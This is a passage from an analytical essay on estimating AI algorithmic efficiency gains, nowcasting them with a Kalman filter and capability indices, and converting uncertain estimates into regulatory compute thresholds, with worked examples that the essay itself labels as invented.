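The three intervals from late 2025 and the one from February 2026 all include the range from 2× to 40×. Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different methods all point to gains of several times a year. But the estimates are less independent than they look. MIRI took its compute figures from Epoch AI, Ho worked on two of the studies and made the February judgement himself, and Tadepalli's pool includes results from the 2024 study and from Gundlach and colleagues. Averaging the table's rows as if each were separate evidence would count some evidence more than once, as happens when a factor model includes near-duplicate series.

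### Two versions of the 2024 study

The 2024 study has two vintages, the first version from March and the one Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Both have a headline halving time of 8 months, but the underlying results changed.

| Halving time in months | March 2024 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 8 (95%: 5 to 14) | 8 (90%: 2 to 22) |
| Preferred statistical model | 8.4 (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
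| Several models pooled | 7.8 (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preferred model's estimate rose from 2.7× to 3.9× a year, enough to change a two-year projection by a factor of 2.1, but the headline did not reflect this revision.

The headline interval became much wider, but the table suggests that most of this apparent increase in uncertainty came from a decision to put a different result first. The first headline interval came from the preferred model, while the second matches the pooled results, which had a wide interval from the start. Epoch AI attributes the change to updated data. The conference paper's abstract calls the wider interval a 90 percent interval, and its main text calls it a 95 percent interval. Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, but according to Epoch AI it made little difference to the numbers.

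A statistical agency would list these changes separately, as new data, a corrected error and a change of method. Users of the 3× figure can find them only by comparing the two papers line by line.

### Gains that depend on scale

The work of Gundlach and colleagues resembles a benchmark revision, because it changes what the figure means. They define the gain from a new method as a function of compute. If the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new one needs

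C / f(C)

Most earlier estimates treat *f* as a constant, which means a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Ho and colleagues had also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time. These formulas fitted the historical data almost as well, so the data could not show which assumption was right.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The extrapolated gain at the scale of leading models is in the thousands.

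Most other innovations gave small gains that did not depend on scale, and their benefits overlapped. Four improvements to the transformer would have given a combined gain of 3.4× if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they gave 1.3×. The gains reported in papers introducing an innovation were usually larger than those measured in later comparisons, which is a reason to discount developers' statements about their own methods.

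For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 6,930×. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The main ones were the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year.

They compare their total with a gain of 22,000× from the 2024 study and conclude that a factor of about 3 is unexplained. But the 22,000× covers only 2014 to 2023. At 2.8× a year, eleven years would give about 93,000×, and the unexplained factor would be about 13. It is fairer to compare the annual rates, 2.8× and 2.23×.

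When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline design. Suppose developers stopped inventing anything and trained the same modern design with more compute each year. Efficiency measured against an LSTM would still grow by about 63 percent a year, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, but efficiency measured against a plain transformer would not grow. Real GDP has a milder version of this problem, since its measured growth can depend on which year's prices economists use.

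This could help a regulator with a fixed compute cap. Developers at the cap would miss the gains that come only from scale, so their effective compute might rise much more slowly than 3× a year. But new methods could still make better use of the permitted compute.

There are two strong reasons not to rely on these results. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to leading models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better training data or post-training, and Epoch AI's post argues that better data may explain most of the progress. In the year before the post, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, so the improvement is hard to explain by scale.

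### Too few vintages for the news and noise test

Mankiw and Shapiro's test of whether revisions are news or noise needs first and later figures for many reference periods. The 2024 study provides them for one period. Its preferred estimate was revised upwards, but that could have happened in either case.

A proper test may be decades away. Suppose revisions remove pure noise, and this noise makes up a fifth of the variance of first figures. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 31 pairs of first and revised figures to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the noise at the usual 5 percent significance level. With one new reference period a year, that would take about three decades. If noise made up half the variance, eight pairs might be enough, but the calculation understates the number needed when samples are that small.

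Other studies cannot easily fill the gap. MIRI's estimate covers later years and a different quantity, so the difference between 3× and 60× is not a revision. Gundlach and colleagues cover the same years as the 2024 study but use a new definition, so their later figure is not a more accurate measurement of the same quantity.

A regulator therefore has no empirical basis for a correction factor like the β that economists use for noisy first figures. It could more realistically treat the studies as imperfect measurements of related quantities, as economists do with GDP and GDI. It would then have to weight the studies largely by judgement about each method's errors.

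### An old rate applied to new years

To estimate the output of AI training in the United States, Korinek and McKelvey multiplied the growth of physical compute by the efficiency gain from the 2024 study. That study's data end in 2023, and the midpoint of its data period is around the start of 2018. They applied the gain to 2024 and 2025, which are on average about seven years after that midpoint.

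Their tables show compute growing by a factor of about 3.1 a year and training output by a factor of about 8.8, which implies an efficiency gain of 2.83× a year. Over the two years, training output grew about 78-fold. If efficiency had grown 10× a year, it would have grown about 980-fold, and the published figure would be too low by a factor of 12. If efficiency had grown 2.23× a year, the figure from Gundlach and colleagues, the published figure would be too high by a factor of 1.6.

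Korinek and McKelvey argue that their main conclusion, that growth is very fast, holds under reasonable alternative assumptions, and all these rates support it. But a compute threshold depends on the level of efficiency, and a 12-fold error in that level is far more serious. BEA also extends old trends, but replaces them once the source data arrive.

Old vintages also stay in use. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper uses the halving time of 8.4 months from the March version of the 2024 study, although the preferred model in the later version gives 6.1 months. Tadepalli asks whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute, and finds that uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the answer more than all the other inputs combined.

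### No final figure to wait for

Tax returns and surveys eventually correct GDP estimates. The closest equivalent for AI efficiency would be to train a new model with old methods, for example by using ten times GPT-4's compute with the techniques of its time. Comparing that model with a current one would directly show how much compute the newer methods save at that scale. But the experiment would cost as much as training a leading model, and the resulting model would already be out of date. The finding would also apply only to that amount of compute and that choice of old methods.

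Compute figures are missing even for current models. Developers publish too little about post-training for researchers to estimate a reliable trend for it, although its effects can be large. Epoch AI's overview estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. An efficiency estimate that leaves out such gains is incomplete in the same way as a GDP estimate that leaves out one of the economy's fastest-growing industries.

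A national growth rate also describes one economy, while AI efficiency differs greatly between developers. Among developers of smaller models in the data of Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft was the most efficient, at about 61 times the level of small developers, while DeepSeek was at only 2.3 times. At 3.5× a year, a 61-fold gap equals more than three years of shared progress. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from how compute is counted. Its small Phi models relied heavily on text generated by other models, and the usual formula leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

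Efficiency varied even among models from the same developer. After adjusting for compute and release period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The differences mattered less for the best models, where compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Under a compute cap, however, developers could no longer compete by adding compute, so how capable the largest permitted model is would depend on their efficiency.

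## Building a nowcast of AI efficiency

A regulator who wants to know today's AI efficiency has studies of past years, plus newer test scores and prices that measure something slightly different. Central banks use a state-space model and a Kalman filter to combine this kind of evidence, and a regulator could do the same. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which collects the organisation's research on the subject, lists reports and data analyses up to September 2026 but no regularly updated estimate of current efficiency. The model below only illustrates what such an estimate would involve. Nobody has fitted it to data, and any numbers without a cited source are invented.

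### A model with two unobserved quantities

The model follows efficiency month by month. Let *e* be the base-10 logarithm of efficiency relative to a base date, so that *e* starts at 0 and reaches 1 after a tenfold gain and 2 after a hundredfold gain. Let *g* be its growth per year on the same scale. A gain of 3× a year is a *g* of 0.48, and 10× a year is a *g* of 1. Then

eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₁/12 + uₜ

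gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The shock *u* is a one-off jump in efficiency, for example when most developers adopt a better training method at about the same time. The shock *w* is a lasting change in the pace of progress. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, which the Kalman filter requires. On a log scale, an estimate of twice the true value also has the same size of error as an estimate of half the true value.

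Each indicator *i* is a noisy and possibly biased measurement:

zᵢₜ = the part of the state that indicator i measures + cᵢ + noise

A retrospective study measures the average of *g* over its data period. A new model's test score and training compute together measure *e* at the time training ended. A price index measures *g* plus the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, so its bias *c* is positive. In months when an indicator has no new figure, the filter skips it and carries the old estimate forward.

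The data alone cannot determine all the biases. If every *c* is unknown, a modeller can add 0.2 to growth, subtract 0.2 from the bias of every growth indicator, and fit the data equally well. The modeller therefore has to set at least one bias from outside the model, for example by assuming that controlled experiments are unbiased.

The modeller also has to choose how much *g* can change. If *w* is always zero, growth never changes, and a study of the years 2012 to 2023 is as informative about today as about its own period. If *w* instead has a standard deviation of 0.05 a month, growth drifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √105, or about 0.5, over the 105 months since the study's midpoint. Even a perfectly accurate study would then leave today's growth rate about as uncertain as Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50×.

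### Placing models and tests on one scale

Test scores are the most frequent indicator, but developers' models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, and few models take every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by fitting one formula to many tests at once:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and α is the slope, which determines how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent.

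A small example shows how the formula compares two models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model C scores 73 percent on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. Models A and C can be compared because model B took both tests, and they are 3 units apart.

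The real dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Ho and colleagues chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the squared errors small. The scale is arbitrary because adding the same number to every *C* and *D* changes no predicted score, so they set the difficulty of one older test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

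Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the original paper is about 24 points. A Bayesian fit now gives each model a 90 percent interval. The slopes differ a lot between tests. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent, a model must gain about 13 index points for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 for WeirdML, a programming test.

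The main alternative is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures how long people need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index isn't tied to an understandable quantity like this, but can combine many more tests. This drawback matters little for a nowcast of efficiency, because the next step converts capability into compute anyway.

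Some features of the index would cause trouble in a nowcast:

- It reduces each model to one number. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images.
- If someone split a test into two similar halves, the fit would give it twice the weight, much as near-duplicate series get too much weight in a factor model.
- It takes each model's best score across settings, including how long the model thinks before answering, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Part of a measured gain may therefore come from using more compute per answer and not from better training.

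The scores also get revised. Epoch AI fits all of them jointly, so a model's score can change when other models have new test results, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 points in an older edition of the index and 141.1 in the September 2026 edition. Epoch AI changed its estimation method between the two. Such changes resemble the benchmark revisions of economic statistics.

### From capability to efficiency

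To get from capability to efficiency, a nowcaster needs to know how much capability extra compute buys. Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return to compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Within a generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

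This result depends heavily on *k*. If capability grows by ΔC a year and compute grows by a factor of *G*, the equation implies

ln(efficiency gain) = ΔC/k − ln G

A lower *k* means that compute explains less of the progress and that each remaining unit of progress corresponds to more compute. The best available capability grew by 0.55 units a year, and the paper's central figures imply that compute grew about 4.5× a year. With both growth rates held fixed, the formula gives results close to the paper's own for each generation of Llama.

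| Source of k | k | Gain per year from the formula | Gain per year in the paper (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5× | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 4.7× | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Average | 0.168 | 5.9× | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22× | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result with suspicion but gives no strong reason to exclude it. Other methods applied to the same data gave central estimates from 2.7× to 20×. Direct comparisons of models with similar capability ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

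More recent scores do not resolve the question. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Llama 2-70B scores 15.2 points above Llama 2-7B, and Llama 3.1-405B scores 13.6 points above Llama 3.1-8B. If Meta trained every size in a generation on the same amount of text, the larger model used about 10 times the compute of the smaller one in Llama 2 and about 50 times in Llama 3.1. Under that assumption, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 15.2 points in Llama 2 but only 8.0 points in Llama 3.1. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives the following efficiency gains.

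| Value of ten times the compute | If compute grew 4.5× a year | If compute did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 15.2 points | 1.8× | 8× |
| 8.0 points | 13× | 57× |

The right-hand column reflects Epoch AI's observation that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute. Outsiders cannot easily check which column is closer to the truth, since compute figures are scarcest for closed and recent models. The table covers almost the same range as Epoch AI's interval of 2× to 50×, even though the rise of 14 points a year is publicly observable, so better tests would do little to narrow the range. A regulator would gain more from compute figures for leading models, or from a new family of models trained at several sizes with current methods.

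The conversion also magnifies small errors in capability. To see whether AI companies tune their models to the tests they report results on, Ho and colleagues compared recent tests of that kind with recent tests that companies don't report. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the bias is real, it would overstate the efficiency of current models by a factor of exp(0.12/0.168), or about 2.

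### One update in numbers

Suppose the last firm estimate of efficiency is exactly a year old, and the regulator has had no data since. Let *e* be 0 at that date. The regulator starts with Epoch AI's best guess of 10× for the gain over the year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. In base-10 logarithms, the guess is 1.0 and the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.70. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.70/1.28 = 0.545.

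Now a new indicator arrives. It is invented, but it could be an open model with disclosed compute whose test scores suggest a gain of only 4×. In logarithms this is 0.60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. With *K* as the Kalman gain, the update is

K = 0.545² / (0.545² + 0.4²) = 0.297 / 0.457 = 0.65

new estimate = 1.0 + 0.65 × (0.60 − 1.0) = 0.74

new standard deviation = √(0.35 × 0.297) = 0.32

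Converted back from the logarithmic scale, the estimated gain is 5.5×, with an 80 percent interval from 2.1× to 14×. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is about two thirds of the way from the prior's 10× to the indicator's 4×, because the prior was less certain than the indicator.

The update also lowers the estimated growth rate from 10× to 5.5× a year. If no more data arrive for six months and growth continues at the new rate, efficiency will have risen by 10^(1.5 × 0.74), or about 13×, since the last firm estimate. The interval then widens to 3× to 54×, even without new shocks, because an error in the growth rate accumulates every month.

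All these intervals assume that the errors of the indicator and the prior are unrelated, which is doubtful. Many studies take their compute figures from Epoch AI, so a mistake in those figures could affect both. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance after the update is

(1 − K)²P + K²R + 2K(1 − K)ρ√(PR)

where *P* is the prior variance and *R* is the variance of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.39 instead of 0.32. The estimate of 5.5× should then have an interval from 1.7× to 17.5×, but a filter that ignores the correlation would still report 2.1× to 14×.

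Adding a second indicator can make the overconfidence worse. Suppose the second indicator also gives 4×, with the same amount of noise. If the filter treats the two as independent, its estimate is 4.9× with an interval from 2.3× to 10×. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the correct estimate is 5.3× with an interval from 2.2× to 13×, hardly different from the result with one indicator.

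Tests of AI models probably share errors. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the results of 17 tests. One would expect most of this agreement if the tests measure the same general capability. But the correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones, so tests of similar skills seem to share something beyond general capability. A nowcaster could treat all tests in one category as a single indicator, or estimate the correlations and include them in the filter.

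A nowcast should also account for uncertainty in the capability scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on a similar capability score, calculates the index many times with different plausible sets of scores and combines the results. A nowcaster could do the same with the Kalman filter.

### Detecting an acceleration

A filter tuned for small changes in growth will be slow to detect a sudden acceleration in progress. Ho and colleagues tested whether capability scores could be used to detect an acceleration early. They simulated models and tests, doubled the pace of progress on a certain date, and fitted two straight lines to the best scores. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

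With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. But the method raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations without acceleration, and this share ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed.

With so many false alarms, a single alarm is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the pace has doubled, and the test catches every real doubling. After an alarm, the probability of a real doubling is

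0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) = 0.23

A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise it to 44 percent. The paper recommends using the method, along with other evidence, to decide when to investigate.

Applied to real data from 2023 onwards, the method found a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just under the paper's threshold of 2×, but an exact doubling could easily have produced an estimate slightly below 2.

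Much of the acceleration in capability probably came from better methods, including methods that use more compute to answer each question. Faster growth in compute can also accelerate capability, but with *k* at 0.168, it could explain the whole change only if compute's annual growth factor had risen more than sevenfold, for example from 4.5× to 33× a year, which is hard to believe.

Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from the tests. More than half of the tests in the dataset date from 2024 or later, and many of the new ones cover mathematics and programming, where recent models are strongest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, the exception being an index built from WeirdML alone. Using a single test avoids a changing mix, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results for models that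 predate the acceleration, and the test allows models few attempts and no outside tools. A nowcaster should therefore check an apparent acceleration on a fixed set of tests.

The break was also hard to use at the time. A trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose this cutoff as the least favourable for their forecast, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. Every later model in their data that set a new record was a reasoning model. A forecaster looking only at past scores could not have known how much these models would change the trend.

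People also raise alarms based on single models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued in 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Record scores on Epoch AI's index have since stayed close to a line rising by 14 points a year, although that series does not include Mythos Preview. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at several indicators instead. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50 percent success rate, but well within the margin of error. In the filter, one surprising model should move the estimate of efficiency more than the estimate of its growth rate until other models confirm the change.

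### Testing the nowcast on past data

Like a nowcast of GDP, a nowcast of AI efficiency should at least beat a naive forecast. The obvious choice is a constant-rate forecast, which extends the latest published growth rate to today. To compare the two, a researcher would run both for a series of past dates, using only the data available on each date, and measure their errors in logarithms. The researcher should also check that about 80 percent of the 80 percent intervals contain the outcome.

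Epoch AI's study of acceleration can serve as a template for this. Epoch AI fitted eight possible trends, including a constant rate, to data up to a cut-off date and used them to predict later scores. It then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the process. It measured prediction errors up to 12 months ahead, with six months as the main horizon. For the index, the first cut-off was June 2024.

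However, the study used a single recent version of the scores, so its "June 2024" data contained capability estimates that depended on later models and tests. Orphanides's work on the Taylor rule showed how misleading such data can be.

For AI, researchers can still reconstruct only some of the old vintages. The project behind *Frontier Lag* saved a copy of the April 2026 index data in a public archive. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the code for the index is public, so a researcher could also take a current dataset, remove all models and tests from after a chosen date, and fit the scores again. This would show what the method would have estimated with less data. However, the remaining data would still include later corrections to individual test scores and compute estimates, so the nowcast would probably look somewhat more accurate than it would have been at the time.

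Testing the nowcast also requires something to compare it with, because AI efficiency has no final figure. One substitute is the estimate that the same method gives two years later, when more models have come out and researchers know more about their compute. This takes little extra work, but it can't reveal errors that both estimates share. If *k* is wrong in the same way both times, the nowcast will look accurate when it isn't. Controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem, but so far they have been too small and narrow for their results to serve as a final figure.

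Another substitute is the score of the next open model whose developer discloses its compute. A nowcast of efficiency implies a prediction for that score:

predicted C = C of an older model + k ln(ratio of their compute) + k ln(efficiency gain)

If the two models used the same amount of compute, the middle term is zero. After one year, a gain of 10× instead of 3× would raise the predicted score by 0.168 × ln(10/3) = 0.20 units, or about 5 points on the index. The 90 percent interval for gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, is 7.5 points wide, so measurement error alone makes a single model a weak test. Models also differ in efficiency for reasons unrelated to time. If the spread that Mertens and colleagues found within developers applies here, it would take about six models, excluding distilled ones, to reduce the standard error to half the 5-point difference.

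The history is also short, with only four separate six-month periods between June 2024 and October 2026. If the nowcast were no better than the constant-rate forecast, it would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of beating it in all four.

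## Turning an uncertain estimate into a compute threshold

A nowcast of AI efficiency gives a central estimate and a range, but a compute threshold has to be one number, so the regulator has to choose which point in the range to act on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of 2× to 50× a year, which means the loosest and tightest choices differ by a factor of 25.

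### The threshold formula

To keep the effective compute of the largest permitted run constant while efficiency grows, the regulator needs

threshold = permitted effective compute / estimated efficiency gain since the base date

The table shows what a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on the base date would become a year later under different estimates of the gain. The last two rows use the updated estimate of 5.5× from the worked example of a nowcast. The last column shows how long a cluster of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia processor for AI work, would need to reach the cap at its rated speed. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), leaves clusters up to this size unmonitored.

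| Estimate | Assumed gain | Threshold after one year (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies | 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 243 days |
| Central estimate | 10× | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Its 90th percentile | 50× | 2 × 10²² | 15 days |
| Updated central estimate | 5.5× | 1.8 × 10²³ | 133 days |
| Its 90th percentile | 14× | 7 × 10²² | 52 days |

The 3× figure covers models up to 2023, but estimates of that age are still in official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. If the true gain is 10× a year, a threshold based on 3× permits about 3.3 times the intended effective compute after one year.

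With the updated estimate, a cautious regulator can set a threshold 3.5 times as high as before. About half of that increase, on a log scale, comes from the lower central estimate. The rest comes from the narrower range, whose 90th percentile is now 2.6 times the central estimate instead of 5 times. Better data can therefore raise a cautious regulator's threshold even when they confirm the old central estimate. If the new indicator had shown a gain of exactly 10×, the 90th percentile would have fallen from 50× to 26×, and the threshold would have risen to 3.9 × 10²². The threshold would have fallen only if the indicator had shown a gain above about 28×.

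When no new data arrive, the cautious threshold falls faster than the central one. After six more months without a new figure, the central estimate in the example is 13× and its 90th percentile is 54×, so the central threshold has fallen by a factor of 2.3 and the cautious one by almost 4. Developers could slow these declines by publishing their compute figures, but they would have an incentive to publish only those that make efficiency growth look slow.

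A very low cap is also hard to enforce. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, an unprecedentedly long run that might be detectable. They would need only 15 days to reach a cap 50 times lower, 2 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, but dividing it by 50 leaves 2 × 10²⁰, which a single A100 can perform in about a week.

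The formula assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if progress is scale-free, capability depends only on the product of efficiency and training compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress isn't scale-free. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of about 7.9×, compared with thousands of times at the scale of leading models.

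A lower threshold may therefore limit developers to a scale at which new methods help less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain of 10× at 10²⁴ FLOP shrinks by a third for every tenfold reduction in compute. The threshold that keeps effective compute constant is then 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, where the gain is 7.1×. The simple formula gives 10²³, which is too tight. To correct it, a regulator would need efficiency estimates at several scales, which nobody has yet for current methods.

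### Choosing the percentile from the costs of error

The 90th percentile is the right choice only for a particular ratio of costs. Let *a* be the base-10 logarithm of the gain the regulator assumes, and *e* the logarithm of the true gain. If *e* is larger than *a*, the threshold is too loose by a factor of 10^(e − a). If it is smaller, the threshold is too tight. Suppose each factor of ten costs *L* on the loose side and *M* on the tight side. The expected cost is

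L × E[max(e − a, 0)] + M × E[max(a − e, 0)]

Let *p* be the probability that the true gain is below the assumed one. If the regulator increases *a* by a small amount δ, it saves *L*δ with probability 1 − *p*, when the threshold was too loose. With probability *p* the threshold was already too tight, and the change costs another *M*δ. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

L(1 − p) = Mp

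p = L / (L + M)

If a threshold that is too loose does nine times as much harm as one that is too tight by the same amount, *p* is 0.9, and the regulator should assume the 90th percentile of the gain. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, shows that a quantile is the best forecast under losses of this shape, whereas the mean is best under squared error. The cautious forecast is deliberately biased. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* adds that the best amount of bias generally changes over time with the uncertainty, which is why the cautious threshold loosens when the range narrows.

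| Cost of too loose compared with too tight | Percentile | Threshold with the old range (FLOP) | Threshold with the updated range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 4.3 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 2 × 10²² | 7 × 10²² |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²² |

The last row depends on the far tail of a normal distribution, and there is little evidence about that tail. Epoch AI also acknowledges in its post that the old range might change from one day to the next.

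The same calculation shows how bad one error must be relative to the other to justify a threshold that a regulator has already chosen. With the old range, a threshold based on 3× is the best choice only if being too tight is about five times as bad as being too loose. Leaving the threshold at 10²⁴ for the year is the best choice only if being too tight is 29 times as bad. A regulator who leaves it there while waiting for better evidence is acting as if that were true, though few people who want a cap would defend that ratio.

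At a loss ratio of nine to one, the threshold based on 3× has more than five times the expected loss of the one based on the 90th percentile. Adding the new indicator then reduces the expected loss by another 40 percent. By this measure, replacing the old figure helps much more than adding one new indicator.

### What an error costs in each direction

Nobody has measured the nine-to-one ratio, and there are arguments for a high ratio and for a lower one. The case for a high ratio rests mainly on irreversibility. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classifies developing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on different chips. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Even if a developer deleted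 every copy, it would have no way to prove that to another government.

Containing such a model would also be much harder than preventing its training. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training but only a few to run. To prevent its use, inspectors would therefore have to monitor far smaller clusters than a cap on training requires.

A cap that is too low, on the other hand, would deprive people of the improvements that new models would have brought, such as better medical or scientific tools. This loss is limited because MIRI's draft lets people continue to use existing models, including those above the cap. Regulators can also end the loss by raising the cap, although that wouldn't make up for the years people went without those improvements.

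For a threshold that only triggers an assessment, the ratio is probably lower, because other checks may find a risky model that the threshold misses. A low threshold also covers many more developers, and Heim and Koessler warn of heavy burdens on startups and academics and high oversight costs for regulators. They note that efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, because a risky model needs less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can reach a given capability.

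Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold tied to the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But the compute of the largest runs has grown about 5× a year, so that threshold would rise from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year. If efficiency improved 10× over the same year, the threshold formula would instead lower the 10²⁵ threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP. The tied threshold would keep the workload manageable, but the effective compute of the largest unassessed model would grow 50-fold.

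The calculations so far assume that the permitted level of effective compute is correct, but nobody knows which level is dangerous. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the dangerous level is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 (an invented value). A 90 percent safety margin is then a factor of 19. The margin for the old range of efficiency gains is a factor of 5. A regulator who applies both margins sets the threshold 96 times lower than the central estimates imply. This is too cautious if setting the threshold too high is nine times as bad as setting it too low, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far off in the dangerous direction.

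If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

√(0.545² + 1²) = 1.14

Better efficiency data helps a regulator less when the dangerous level is more uncertain. The correct joint margin is 10^(1.28 × 1.14), or about 29×, and the updated efficiency estimate reduces it only to 22×. This loosens the threshold by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 if the dangerous level were known.

### Why a smaller cut is not the cautious choice

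Central banks often respond to doubtful data by changing the interest rate less. A regulator that copied this would cut the threshold less when it distrusted an efficiency estimate. Suppose the estimate is a 10× efficiency gain over a year, and the regulator makes half the cut on a log scale, dividing the threshold by 3.2. If the estimate was right, the permitted effective compute grows by a factor of 3.2 that year, and by another factor of 3.2 every year the regulator does the same.

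Leaving a compute threshold unchanged is not neutral, because a fixed threshold loosens as efficiency grows. It permits 10 percent more effective compute every month if efficiency grows 3× a year, and 21 percent more if it grows 10× a year. The correction for noise should therefore pull a new estimate towards the continued growth the regulator already expected, rather than towards no change.

In the earlier update, an indicator reading of 4× lowered the estimate from 10× to 5.5×. If the regulator had trusted the indicator less, the estimate would have stayed closer to 10× and the regulator would have cut the threshold further. If it had ignored the indicator, it would have cut the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its original value.

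Brainard's formula, which recommends a smaller action when its effect is uncertain, leads to the same conclusion. Here the action is the number of FLOP the regulator permits, and its uncertain effect is the capability that developers get from each of them. Suppose the gain is either 5× or 20× with equal probability, and the cost is the squared distance from an effective compute of 10²⁴. Dividing by the average gain of 12.5 gives a threshold of 8 × 10²². Brainard's formula gives

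12.5 / (12.5² + 7.5²) × 10²⁴ = 5.9 × 10²²

The smaller action is the lower threshold, which means a larger change from last year.

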